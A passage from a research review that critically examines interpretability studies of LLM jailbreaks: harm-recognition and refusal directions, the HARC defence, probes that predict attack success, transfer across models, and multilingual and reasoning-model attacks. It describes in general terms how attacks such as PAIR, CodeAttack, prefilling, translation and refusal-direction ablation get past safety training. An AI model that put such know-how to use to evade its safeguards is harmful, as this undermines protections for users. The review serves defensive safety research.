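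PAIR prompts may produce a refusal signal that something else outweighs, or the direction may reflect refusal without controlling it by layer 27. Chua and colleagues can't distinguish these possibilities because they didn't edit the activations on PAIR prompts. If restoring the harmfulness signal made the model refuse, that would be good evidence that losing the signal helped the attack succeed.

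There is also some reason to doubt the harmfulness reading for PAIR, because some of its negative value may reflect how PAIR phrases its requests. The reading was most negative in the first few layers and the last few, and the first layers capture little of a prompt's meaning. The harmful and harmless prompts used to find the direction came from different datasets, AdvBench and UltraChat, which differ in style as well as subject.

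The pattern is less clear in Qwen 2.5 7B. CodeAttack again overlapped with benign prompts, but DAN and PAIR had moderate to high harmfulness and refusal signals, so neither attack fully suppressed harm recognition or refusal. Elsewhere in the same appendix, Chua and colleagues write that PAIR drives the harmfulness signal negative in both models, which is hard to reconcile with the plotted values.

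### Harm recognition during the reply

Chua and colleagues computed new directions to measure the signals during the reply. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of reply: harmless answers, refusals, and harmful answers obtained by ablating the refusal direction. The reply's harmfulness direction is the harmful average minus the harmless one, and its refusal direction is the refusal average minus the harmful one.

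With DAN and PAIR, the harm recognition and refusal signals were both strong while the model wrote its harmful answer. Harm recognition therefore seems to return even when it was missing as the model read the prompt. Chua and colleagues argue that the refusal signal also returns, but too late to change an answer the model has already begun.

The size of this recovery is uncertain. The plot shows each attack at the reply position where the signal peaks, which makes the recovery look as large as possible. The harmfulness direction also comes from comparing texts on different subjects, so a high value may show only that the model is writing about a dangerous topic.

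Prefilling attacks, in which the attacker supplies the first words of the model's answer, provide evidence that the start of the reply matters. Under these attacks, a model can comply even though it still represents the request as harmful. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) traces this failure to a window of several early tokens and shows that transplanting the internal state from a refusal into the model restores refusal. This is stronger evidence than a plot of signals because the intervention changes the outcome. The paper also reports finding no compact internal means of controlling the decision to refuse, so one direction may not be enough.

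### Training the two signals to rise together

If attacks work by separating harm recognition from refusal, a model in which the two can't be separated should be harder to attack. Chua and colleagues tried to produce such a model with HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

Let h be the cosine between the activation and the harmfulness direction at the end of the request, and let f be the cosine with the refusal direction at the template. For a harmful prompt, the loss is:

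loss = max(0, 0.5 − h) + max(0, 0.5 − f)

If h is 0.6 and f is 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, and training raises the refusal signal. For harmless prompts, the loss penalises any positive value of h or f. Chua and colleagues apply the same formulas to the first 32 tokens of the reply. They also train the model to refuse harmful prompts, and they penalise changes to its answers to harmless ones.

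Averaged over four attacks, the attack score fell from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen 2.5 7B, a factor of about 4.7 in each. The score is an average harmfulness rating, although Chua and colleagues call it an attack success rate. A judge rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the mean to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.430 therefore means an average rating of 2.72, not that 43% of attacks worked.

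The 4.7-fold cut shows that the training works, but it doesn't show that coupling is the reason. Chua and colleagues also trained versions without some of the components, and these are more informative. The averages here cover PAIR, the persuasion attack PAP, and CodeAttack:

| Training | Llama: average | Llama: CodeAttack | Qwen: average | Qwen: CodeAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.492 | 0.350 | 0.631 | 0.417 |
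| Refusals only | 0.180 | 0.455 | 0.312 | 0.505 |
| Refusals, with harmless answers preserved | 0.233 | 0.390 | 0.400 | 0.490 |
| The same, plus coupling in the prompt | 0.120 | 0.270 | 0.147 | 0.270 |
| The same, plus coupling in the reply | 0.113 | 0.220 | 0.217 | 0.330 |
| The same, plus coupling in both | 0.120 | 0.290 | 0.173 | 0.340 |

Without coupling, training on refusals while preserving harmless answers accounts for about 70% of the total reduction in Llama and half of it in Qwen. Adding coupling cuts the remaining score roughly in half, so it helps, but much less than the headline figure suggests.

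The results don't closely match the explanation behind the method either. Chua and colleagues argue that coupling in the prompt can't be enough, because CodeAttack suppresses both signals there and harm recognition returns only during the reply. Against CodeAttack, coupling in the reply worked best in Llama, but coupling in the prompt worked best in Qwen. In both models, coupling at both positions did worse against this attack than coupling in the prompt alone. The main benefit of using both positions was fewer refusals of harmless requests.

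Another training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), did better on Llama without using these directions, lowering the four-attack average to 0.067. It also made the model refuse 49% of safe prompts on one test, compared with 3.5% for HARC, and did much worse than HARC on Qwen. Still, a defence can stop most of these attacks without targeting the gap between harm recognition and refusal.

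The loss function rewards high values of both signals on harmful prompts but has no term that makes one depend on the other. Training did bring the harmfulness and refusal directions closer together in the targeted layers and later ones, so some coupling occurred. But the defence might work mainly because the refusal signal is stronger.

The best evidence about mechanism comes from how internal representations of the attack prompts shifted after training. In Llama, DAN and PAIR prompts moved into the region of plain harmful requests, with both signals active, while CodeAttack prompts stayed near benign ones. HARC also reduced CodeAttack the least, by 17% in Llama and 18% in Qwen. These results fit the idea that HARC can strengthen an existing signal but can't create one.

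An unfamiliar format would explain the result equally well. The training data included none of the CodeAttack test prompts, and ordinary refusal training on the same data made CodeAttack more effective. But HARC did help in Llama 3.1 70B, where it cut the CodeAttack score from 0.688 to 0.242. Larger models may recognise more of the harm in code, or their refusal training may carry over to code more easily.

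### The layers at which attacks take effect

Attacks could also differ in how early they change the computation. Xu and colleagues measured this for 13 attacks with a quantity they call depth of disruption. For each attack and layer, they averaged the activations of successful prompts, averaged those of failed prompts, and took the distance between the two averages:

depth of disruption = distance(mean of successes, mean of failures)

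Because both averages come from the same attack, this avoids the shared baseline of plain harmful requests that complicates the comparison of jailbreak vectors.

Xu and colleagues report that, for most attacks, successful and failed attempts differed most in the final layers. The shifts were sharp and near the output for PAIR, for a cipher attack, and for an attack that makes small random changes to the text. Successes and failures diverged gradually from the middle layers onwards for two other attacks, one that mutates prompt templates and one that translates requests into different languages. The researchers interpret the sharp shifts as direct disruption of high-level meaning and the gradual ones as progressive manipulation of reasoning.

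A large difference in the final layers is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because activations there will differ between a model about to answer and one about to refuse, whatever the attack did in earlier layers. Differences in earlier layers are more informative, but for these two attacks they may only reflect differences in the prompts' text. If some templates or languages work better than others, successful and failed prompts will differ in wording, which is enough to make their activations differ. Comparing successes and failures within one language or template would remove this problem.

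Chua and colleagues' measurements across layers suggest that the attacks' effects begin to differ well before the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness signal stayed active from layer 12 to layer 28 for DAN prompts but was near zero at every layer for CodeAttack. If the model never represents a request as harmful, the attack has no harmfulness signal to override in later layers.

Wagle and colleagues describe a third pattern, in which the model's representations of jailbreak prompts start out mixed with those of harmless prompts and move into the region of harmful requests by layer 15. They interpret this as attacks gradually steering the model into unsafe territory. It could equally mean that the model gradually recognises the prompts as harmful and answers anyway. The study included only four successful attacks, so neither interpretation has much support.

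### How many patterns the evidence supports

Two patterns have reasonable support. In the first, the model's harm signal is active but the model doesn't refuse. This happens with persona framing in Llama and with many persuasion prompts in Qwen2, and the prefilling experiments show that restoring a refusing state reverses a failure of this kind. In the second, neither the harm signal nor the refusal signal is active, as with requests hidden in code. This pattern appeared in both of Chua and colleagues' main models, but no one has shown that the missing harm signal causes the model to comply.

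The evidence for the third pattern, in which harm recognition fails while refusal stays active, comes mostly from PAIR attacks on a single model. PAIR and persuasion attacks both rephrase a request in fluent, ordinary language, so they might well score as similar on a measure of text diversity. If the PAIR result is correct, the two kinds of attack can affect harm recognition in opposite ways.

Chua and colleagues tested three attacks and found three patterns, but only three were likely for successful attacks. Two signals that can each be active or suppressed give four combinations, and a model normally refuses when both are active. Their plot also couldn't have revealed a mechanism that works through another signal. For example, an attack that interfered only after the refusal signal had formed would look the same as a plain harmful request.

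The activations contain differences that these two axes miss. Xu and colleagues tested a filter that reads a model's hidden states, and it stopped every successful attack of a similar code-based type on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The filter may detect the unusual format instead of the harm, but it still separates prompts that look almost benign on Chua and colleagues' plot. A single harmfulness direction may also be too crude, since Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do.

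The number of patterns can depend on what researchers measure. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) finds three other patterns by looking only at how replies begin. It compares the most likely first token under attack with the 100 most likely first tokens for the plain request. A risky first token under attack may be on that list and already risky for the plain request, on the list but risky only under attack, or not on the list. In Gemma 4, 76% of the risky first tokens were not on the list, while in Qwen 3.8, 57% were on the list but risky only under attack. These figures combine nine ways of transforming a prompt, so they show that the mix of patterns differs between models but not which attacks produce which pattern.

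## Why do probes trained on some attacks fail on others?

Kirch and colleagues found that their probes predicted jailbreak success well for the types of attack used in training but poorly for new ones, and concluded that jailbreaks rely on different mechanisms. But a probe can also fail on a new attack for reasons unrelated to mechanism, and the study rules out only some of them.

### The test on unseen attacks

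Kirch and colleagues released the study in 2024 and a revised version in November 2025. They tried each of 300 harmful requests once unchanged and once with each of 35 attack methods, for 10,800 attempts. The methods included personas, dictated openings, invented dialogues placed before the request, letter substitutions and encodings. A language model judged whether each reply was harmful.

The probes used the activation of the prompt's last token, averaged over all the model's layers. A linear probe can only use signals that lie along one direction, so Kirch and colleagues also trained two small neural networks, an MLP with eight hidden units and a two-layer transformer, which can respond to combinations of signals. They trained all the probes on equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would be right half the time, and kept a fifth of the data for testing.

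To test transfer, they left one of the ten most successful attacks out of the training data, tested the probes on it, and repeated this for the other nine. The known-attack column gives the range across the three kinds of probe, and the last three columns give average accuracy on the left-out attacks.

| Model | Median attack success | Best attack's success | Known attacks | Unseen: linear | Unseen: MLP | Unseen: transformer |
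| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | 4% | 35% | 70–77% | 47% | 52% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 40% | 86–88% | 62% | 55% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 14% | 81–83% | 64% | 55% | 62% |
| Ministral 8B | 26% | over 90% | 87–89% | 79% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | over 60% | 79–81% | 41% | 51% | 48% |

Accuracy on an unseen attack often fell below 50%, except on Ministral, which Kirch and colleagues describe as lacking safety fine-tuning. Averaged over the five models, accuracy on unseen attacks was 59% for the linear probe, 57% for the MLP and 61% for the transformer, so the non-linear probes were not clearly better at transfer.

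The poor transfer is more informative because every attack used the same 300 requests. An unseen attack therefore introduced no new subjects, and a probe that had only learned which requests a model tends to answer should have had some success on it.

### Steering with the probes

To test whether the features they had found affect behaviour, Kirch and colleagues used the probes to edit activations in each model's middle layer while it answered 100 plain harmful requests. For the linear probe, they added or subtracted a multiple of its weights. A non-linear probe has no single direction to add, so they changed the activation in small steps:

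x′ = x − η × (gradient of the loss at x)

The loss is low when the probe's output is near a chosen target, and η sets the size of each step. Repeating the step moves the activation towards a state that the probe classifies as a successful jailbreak, or away from one. The researchers chose settings that had little effect on the models' general knowledge scores. These are the shares of requests that got harmful answers with the MLP probe:

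| Model | No edit | Towards success | Away from success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | 21% | 53% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 39% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14% | 39% | 2% |
| Ministral 8B | 45% | 54% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14% | 20% | 12% |

On average, the MLP edits raised the share of harmful answers from 21% to 41% or cut it to 4.8%. The linear edits raised it only to 27.8% or cut it only to 15.2%. Kirch and colleagues conclude that the features are causal and that the models encode them non-linearly.

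The causal claim has fair support outside Qwen, although a comparison with random edits of the same size would have strengthened it. The claim about non-linearity is weaker because it depends on averaging over layers. When the researchers trained the probes on one middle layer, the linear edits worked better than the MLP edits in both directions, raising harmful answers to 33.4% rather than 22.0% and lowering them to 13.2% rather than 16.2%. The researchers screened these edits only for coherent answers, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable.

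Neither set of results supports the claim that jailbreaks use distinct mechanisms. The probes were trained on many attacks at once, and the edits changed how models handled requests without an attack. This suggests that the probes detected something close to a general tendency to comply. To test for distinct mechanisms, the researchers could have trained a probe on all but one attack and then checked whether steering with that probe stopped the omitted attack.

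### Accuracy and ranking

A probe predicts that an attempt will succeed when its score for that attempt passes a threshold, usually 0.5, so its accuracy depends on the scores' values as well as their order. Suppose 30 of 300 attempts with a new attack succeed, and the attack's odd format raises all the scores, so that failures score 0.6 to 0.7 and successes 0.8 to 0.9. The probe predicts success every time and is right for only 10% of attempts, even though it ranks every success above every failure. With a threshold of 0.75, it would classify every attempt correctly.

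AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen successful attack scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking. Kirch and colleagues measured transfer by accuracy, which can't distinguish a shifted threshold from a poor ranking.

The paper's figures suggest that the probes predicted success too often. Half of the attempts in the training data were successes, but the probes were apparently tested on all attempts from each unseen attack, and most of those failed in every model except perhaps Ministral and Qwen. On Llama 3.2, no attack worked more than 14% of the time, so always predicting failure would have been right at least 86% of the time. The linear probe's accuracy averaged 64%. At most 14 of its 36 errors per 100 prompts could be missed successes, so at least 22 were failures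 that it classified as successes. A shifted threshold would produce this pattern, but so would a probe that couldn't distinguish successes from failures at all.

The same bias would have raised accuracy on Ministral, where the ten best attacks worked much more often. So Ministral may be an exception partly because of its success rates, rather than because its jailbreaks have more in common.

With so few successes, a ranking would also be hard to measure. An attack that succeeds 4% of the time has only 12 successes in 300 attempts. Kirch and colleagues' error bars are based on all 300 attempts, so they look small even when nearly all of those attempts fail.

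Studies of a related task, recognising harmful prompts, show that the threshold a probe needs can shift a lot. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports a probe whose scores for unsafe prompts fell from 0.97 on its training source to 0.49 on prompts with different phrasing. It still separated those prompts from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.79. Adding a second source of harmful training prompts raised the unsafe score to 0.89 and barely changed the AUROC, but the probe then flagged 64% of the safe prompts instead of 12%.

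*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found a similar pattern across 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts, holding out one dataset at a time for testing. On Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 with this method. The probe's scores still separated malicious from benign prompts well, but at the usual threshold it caught only 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench when that dataset was held out.

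A probe can also score below chance because it ranks examples backwards, which changing the threshold cannot fix. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise harmful requests from attention patterns in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Kirch and colleagues used. They put 100 harmful requests into jailbreak templates from five families, and 27 of the attacks succeeded. The successful attacks usually got lower harmfulness scores than the failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.220. A filter that blocked attacks with high scores stopped 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones.

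### Recognising the attack instead of its effect

A probe can predict whether familiar attacks will succeed just by identifying which attack was used. Suppose one attack works 90% of the time and another works 10% of the time. A probe that only distinguishes the two can predict success for the first and failure for the second, and it will be right 90% of the time without any information about why either works. Distinguishing those two attacks doesn't help it predict whether an unseen attack will succeed, so its accuracy will fall even if all the attacks share a mechanism.

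Probes could take this shortcut in Kirch and colleagues' data because success rates varied widely between attacks, especially on Ministral, and every known attack appeared in both the training and test sets. Balancing the total numbers of successes and failures doesn't remove it. The researchers didn't compare their probes with a classifier that used only the prompt's length, its wording or the name of the attack.

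Luo and colleagues did make such a comparison. They trained another classifier on the same attention patterns to predict which attacks would succeed, with no request appearing in both the training and test sets. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.930, compared with about 0.774 for a baseline using each template family's success rate. Identifying the family therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the classifier's performance.

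When Luo and colleagues left a whole template family out of training, the probe's AUROC was still 0.875, which looks much better than the transfer that Kirch and colleagues found. But all five families are templates wrapped around the same requests, and three of them had only two successful attacks each. Luo and colleagues say the result doesn't show transfer between fundamentally different kinds of attack. The result also depends on which judge decides whether an attack succeeded. A stricter judge counted only 14 successes, and with its labels they could not separate the probe's performance from knowledge of the family's success rate.

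The evidence that probes respond to format is more direct when the task is to recognise harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) replaced the harmful content of prompts with something harmless but kept the grammar, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe that was 99.5% accurate on the original data recognised only 21% of the altered AdvBench prompts as harmless. After the researchers paraphrased the same prompts to remove the typical phrasing, it recognised 96%. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data.

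Early layers may be especially prone to this. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that a probe on an early layer separated two collections of harmless text with an AUROC of 0.866, but harmful from benign requests with only 0.643. A probe on a middle layer was better at separating harmful from benign requests (0.933) than at separating the two collections (0.792). Kirch and colleagues averaged over all layers, so their main probes received information about format from the early ones.

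Length seems to be a weaker cue, at least for harmfulness. Luo and colleagues found that a classifier using only length reached an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.62. Length could matter more in Kirch and colleagues' data, where some attacks add a few words to a request and others add 25 invented dialogues.

Even when a probe uses such cues, they may not explain why it fails. Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to examine the 50 features with the largest weights in a Llama probe and found that 14 depended on particular datasets. Removing those 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, because other features compensated for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these cues caused the drop on new datasets.

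Good transfer can be just as hard to interpret. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model is supposed to process as data. They trained a separate probe on each of six types of injection in Qwen3 8B and tested each probe on all six. Every combination had an AUROC of 1.000, although probes trained on one type gave less reliable probabilities than a probe trained on all six. The probes detected whether an injection was present, not whether the model would obey it. The six types also used similar templates to demand a fixed output, so the probes could have transferred by recognising that demand, even if the injections had different effects inside the model.

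### Why steering can transfer when probes do not

Ball and colleagues found that subtracting one jailbreak's vector usually stopped jailbreaks of other types. A simple model can produce both this result and the failure of probes to transfer, even though the two seem to conflict.

Suppose a language model computes a refusal score R and refuses when it is above 0.5:

R = h − p

Here h is how strongly the model recognises harm, and p is the pressure from a persona to stay in character. A plain harmful request has h = 1 and p = 0, so R is 1 and the model refuses. Attack A uses a persona that raises p to 0.8. Attack B disguises the request, which lowers h to 0.2. Both attacks reduce R to 0.2, and the model answers. Adding 0.5 to R raises it to 0.7, so the same edit stops both attacks.

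Suppose a probe is trained on attack A alone, using some attempts that fail because the persona is too weak. The table shows two probes that would classify this training data perfectly. One predicts success when p is above 0.5, and the other when p − R is above 0.

| Prompt | h | p | R | Model | Prediction from p | p − R | Prediction from p − R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack A, strong persona | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Answers | Success | 0.6 | Success |
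| Attack A, weak persona | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Refuses | Failure | −0.6 | Failure |
| Attack B, good disguise | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Answers | Failure | −0.2 | Failure |
| Attack B, poor disguise | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | Refuses | Failure | −0.8 | Failure |

Both probes predict that attack B will always fail. If 90% of its attempts succeed, the probes' accuracy on it is 10%. The probe that uses only p gives every attempt with attack B the same score, so it can't rank them. The probe that uses p − R ranks them perfectly, because successful attempts score −0.2 and failed ones score −0.8. It fails only because its threshold is wrong for attack B.

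A probe that used R would have worked on both attacks, but the training data don't favor R over p. Within attack A, h is always 1, so R equals 1 − p and the two signals carry the same information. The trained probe tends to rely on whichever signal varies more in the activations, which could easily be the persona.

When a probe fails to transfer, it has relied on cues specific to its training attacks, but a cue common to all the attacks may still exist. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that there may be universal features their probes could not capture. In their abstract, they write less cautiously that the results reveal distinct internal mechanisms.

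The toy model doesn't quite match the study, though, because the study's probes were trained on many attacks. A probe trained on both A and B can't rely on p alone or h alone, and h − p would be the simplest linear rule that works for both. Training on varied attacks should therefore push a probe towards a cue they share. Most of the probes still transferred poorly, which is some evidence against a shared cue that is strong and easy to read at the end of the prompt.

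Poor transfer to unseen attacks is weaker evidence of different internal failures than it might seem, because the training sets were small. Judging by the sizes of the test sets, the main linear probe for Llama 3.2 was trained on about 790 prompts but had 3,072 weights. With more weights than examples, a probe can usually fit its training data in many ways, and only some of them will use a cue that also works on other attacks. Ministral was the only model with more training prompts (about 4,550) than weights (4,096), and the only one with good transfer. But Qwen had more training prompts than either Llama model and the lowest linear-probe accuracy on unseen attacks, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. The attacks might also share a cue that is clear in only a few layers, which averaging over all layers would dilute.

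### A signal learned without any attacks

One way around these problems is to train a classifier without jailbreaks, so that it can't depend on the quirks of particular attacks. Luo and colleagues trained a harmfulness score on ordinary safe and harmful prompts, then applied it to seven kinds of attack on Llama 3.1 8B. Successful attacks tended to have lower scores, so the table reverses the published AUROCs to show how well a *low* harmfulness score predicts success.

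| Attack | Attempts | Success rate | AUROC with Llama Guard 3 as judge | AUROC with Qwen3 as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG (optimised suffixes) | 100 | 17% | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| AutoDAN (evolved persona prompts) | 100 | 34% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (strategies found by an agent) | 50 | 38% | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| TAP (branching rewrites) | 50 | 16% | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Best-of-N (many random variations) | 200 | 94% | 0.65 | 0.46 |
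| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | 100 | 52% | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Many-shot (long lists of example dialogues) | 200 | 18% | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The success rates are based on Llama Guard 3's classifications. Qwen3 was a much stricter classifier and labeled only 7% of the PAIR attempts as successes, so its figures are noisier. Several of the attacks also used Llama Guard 3 to guide their search, which makes it a less independent classifier.

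GCG adds gibberish to a prompt, while AutoDAN writes fluent persona prompts. Yet the same signal predicts the success of both reasonably well, whichever judge decides what counts as success. We would expect this if the two attacks shared a cue. A probe trained on prompts from only one of them might miss that cue and learn to detect the gibberish or the persona instead.

The signal is close to useless for PAIR and many-shot attacks. Chua and colleagues found that successful PAIR prompts suppressed harm recognition in the same model. The two results are compatible if failed PAIR prompts suppress it just as much, but then something else would have to determine which PAIR prompts succeed. A probe that relied on harm recognition would transfer between GCG and AutoDAN but fail on PAIR, and that failure would reflect a real difference in what makes the attacks work.

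## Do the findings carry over to other models and kinds of attack?

Most of the evidence on failure mechanisms comes from open chat models of about 7 to 14 billion parameters, attacked with a single English prompt. The leading commercial models are probably much larger. They usually reason before they answer, hold long conversations in many languages, and may have filters that check their inputs and outputs. Evidence beyond small chat models is much better for languages and reasoning than for long conversations.

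### Why some jailbreaks transfer between models

If the same jailbreaks work on two models, findings about one model are more likely to apply to the other. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied how jailbreaks transfer between 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They combined 313 harmful requests with 33 jailbreak strategies into 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten replies to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. A prompt's strength on a model is the average score of its ten replies, and the prompt succeeds if at least one reply scores 0.5 or higher.

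To measure how similar two models are, they ran 10,000 harmless instructions through both and recorded the activation of the last token about four-fifths of the way through the layers. Activations from different models can't be compared directly, because the models may use vectors of different lengths. So for each instruction, the researchers found the 100 other instructions with the closest activations in each model, and checked how far the two models agreed:

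similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models / neighbour pairs found in either model

If the two lists for an instruction share 40 entries, they contain 160 different entries, so the similarity is 40/160 = 0.25.

Angell and colleagues then used AUROC to measure how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. Transfer was never weak between highly similar models, but it was also strong between some dissimilar ones. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But only six models were that large, and three were versions of Llama 70B, so the pattern may partly reflect model family.

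A high AUROC can occur without a shared weakness. If some requests are milder than others, or some encodings are too hard for either model to read, the same prompts will tend to succeed or fail on both models.

In the more direct distillation experiment, Angell and colleagues trained a "student" model to imitate another model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with the student's own refusals of harmful ones. They did this for three pairs of models from different families. When Qwen 2.5 14B imitated Gemma 2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and it rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the model it had imitated, both for the fixed set of prompts and for suffixes optimised against the student.

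The student never saw how the other model responded to harmful requests, so it can't have copied that model's refusals. But imitation changes more than the similarity score, and transfer didn't rise closely in step with similarity during training. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not just the limits of safety training. The two explanations are hard to separate, since models that represent text similarly may also generalise similarly from safety training and end up with the same gaps.

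An attack that works on many models probably uses something they share, and one that works on a single model may depend on a quirk of that model, but transfer alone can't establish either. ReNeLLM weakened the main refusal head in Llama 2 7B but not in Vicuna 7B, so an attack can succeed on two models in different ways. An attack can also fail to transfer even though its mechanism is shared. Suppose two models refuse when their refusal signal is above 3, and an attack lowers the signal by 3 in both. If a plain harmful request produces a signal of 5 in one model and 8 in the other, the attack reduces these to 2 and 5, so only the first model answers.

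Model size might also change the number of mechanisms. Larger Qwen 2.5 models had refusal cones with more dimensions, which could give attacks more ways to disable refusal. But one direction was enough to disable refusal in Arditi and colleagues' largest models, and HARC worked on Llama 3.1 70B. The weights of the leading commercial models are private, so outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on them.

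### Other languages

The refusal direction carries over well between languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, ablating the English direction made models answer more harmful requests in all 14 languages tested. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. But translation alone can be an effective jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.9% of harmful requests in English and 82.9% of the same requests in Yoruba.

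Yoruba was the only language in that study with very few digital resources. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 14B in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model answered 4.9% of the harmful requests in English.

| Language | Harmful requests answered | After adding the English refusal direction | English requests answered after ablating this language's direction |
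| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% | 93% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | 6% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | 33% |

Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably control refusal in any language. That is a little too strong for Tajik, because ablating its direction raised the share of Belarusian requests answered from 25% to 72%. These directions may simply be poor estimates, since there is little refusal to measure in a language where the model rarely refuses. Adding the English direction cut harmful answers in Bashkir and Tajik by more than half, so the shared control seems to work in those languages, but the prompts rarely activate it.

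Researchers disagree about why. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* attributes the failures to weaker separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English, but its own measurements don't fit this explanation well. In Llama, the separation score was lower for German (0.22) than for Yoruba (0.32), yet the model answered only 3.5% of the harmful requests in German.

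*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) argues that models usually represent the harm in low-resource-language requests even when they fail to refuse them. Across three models and 23 languages, refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. A harmfulness direction from the high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the other languages, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of them. But harmful prompts scored lower in those languages, so fewer reached the level at which the models refuse. Probes have a similar problem when they rank prompts from new attacks well but the threshold is wrong.

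Aziz and colleagues also used this explanation to develop a partial repair. They trained a small classifier on the high-resource languages and calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language. They then added the harmfulness direction to prompts classified as harmful and removed it from the rest. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from about 34 percentage points to 54.5. The model still answered some harmful prompts after the direction was added, so low scores can't explain every failure. The researchers also measured harmfulness at the prompt's final token, so, as with Ball and colleagues' harmfulness signal, a low score may partly reflect that the model is about to answer.

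Attacks that use another language in different ways may also fail for different reasons. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) compares plain translation, repeated translation, writing a language in another script, and mixing languages within a prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, plain translation worked on every request in Yoruba, and mixing languages worked on 82%. Changing the script worked on 99% of requests in Korean, but on none in Yoruba with two other models.

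Ifebi and colleagues propose that plain translation often leaves a harm signal too weak to trigger refusal, that changing the script can destroy the signal, and that mixing languages disrupts how the model identifies the language. These versions of a request mean roughly the same thing, so a good multilingual embedding model would treat them as near-duplicates. If the three mechanisms are real, a diversity score based on meaning would miss them. However, the study counted any reply that a classifier didn't label a refusal as a success. A model that couldn't read an unfamiliar script might give a confused reply, which would count as a jailbreak. Its failure to read the script would also explain the missing harm signal.

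Attacks in different languages could depend on the same parts of the model to write the harmful answer. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that pruning these parts reduced harmful answers in all ten languages tested.

Plain translation now seems to work less well as an attack on commercial models. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found this in tests on models including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both fairly old. But using human translators instead of machine translation raised success rates by 28.6% for isiXhosa and 30.6% for isiZulu, so poor machine translation had hidden some of the models' weakness. The study measured only the models' replies, so it doesn't show what changed inside them.

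### Models that reason before they answer

A chat model's first word has to begin either a refusal or a compliant answer. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, so it could make that choice when it finishes reading the prompt, while it reasons, or as it switches to the answer.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed much more often than answers to the same prompt in general, so the reasoning influences refusal. In a small Llama model trained on another model's reasoning, the first sentence of the chain was enough to settle the outcome for some prompts. The model usually refused if that sentence described someone asking for help with a crime, and complied if it treated the request as the model's own task.

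The researchers also computed one refusal direction from the end of the prompt and another from the reasoning, and ablated each. Refusals in the table are responses with a harmfulness score below 0.4, including unfinished ones.

| Model | Refusals with no edit | After ablating the prompt direction | After ablating the reasoning direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
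| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

One direction therefore still has a large effect in reasoning models. Ablating it was less reliable on 24 prompts that all four models normally refused, where average harmfulness ranged from 0.29 to 0.89. Ablation also typically cut scores on difficult reasoning tests by 5% to 30%, a much larger drop than Arditi and colleagues found in chat models. The prompt and reasoning directions generally had low cosine similarity, which Yamaguchi and colleagues take as a sign that several directions contribute to refusal.

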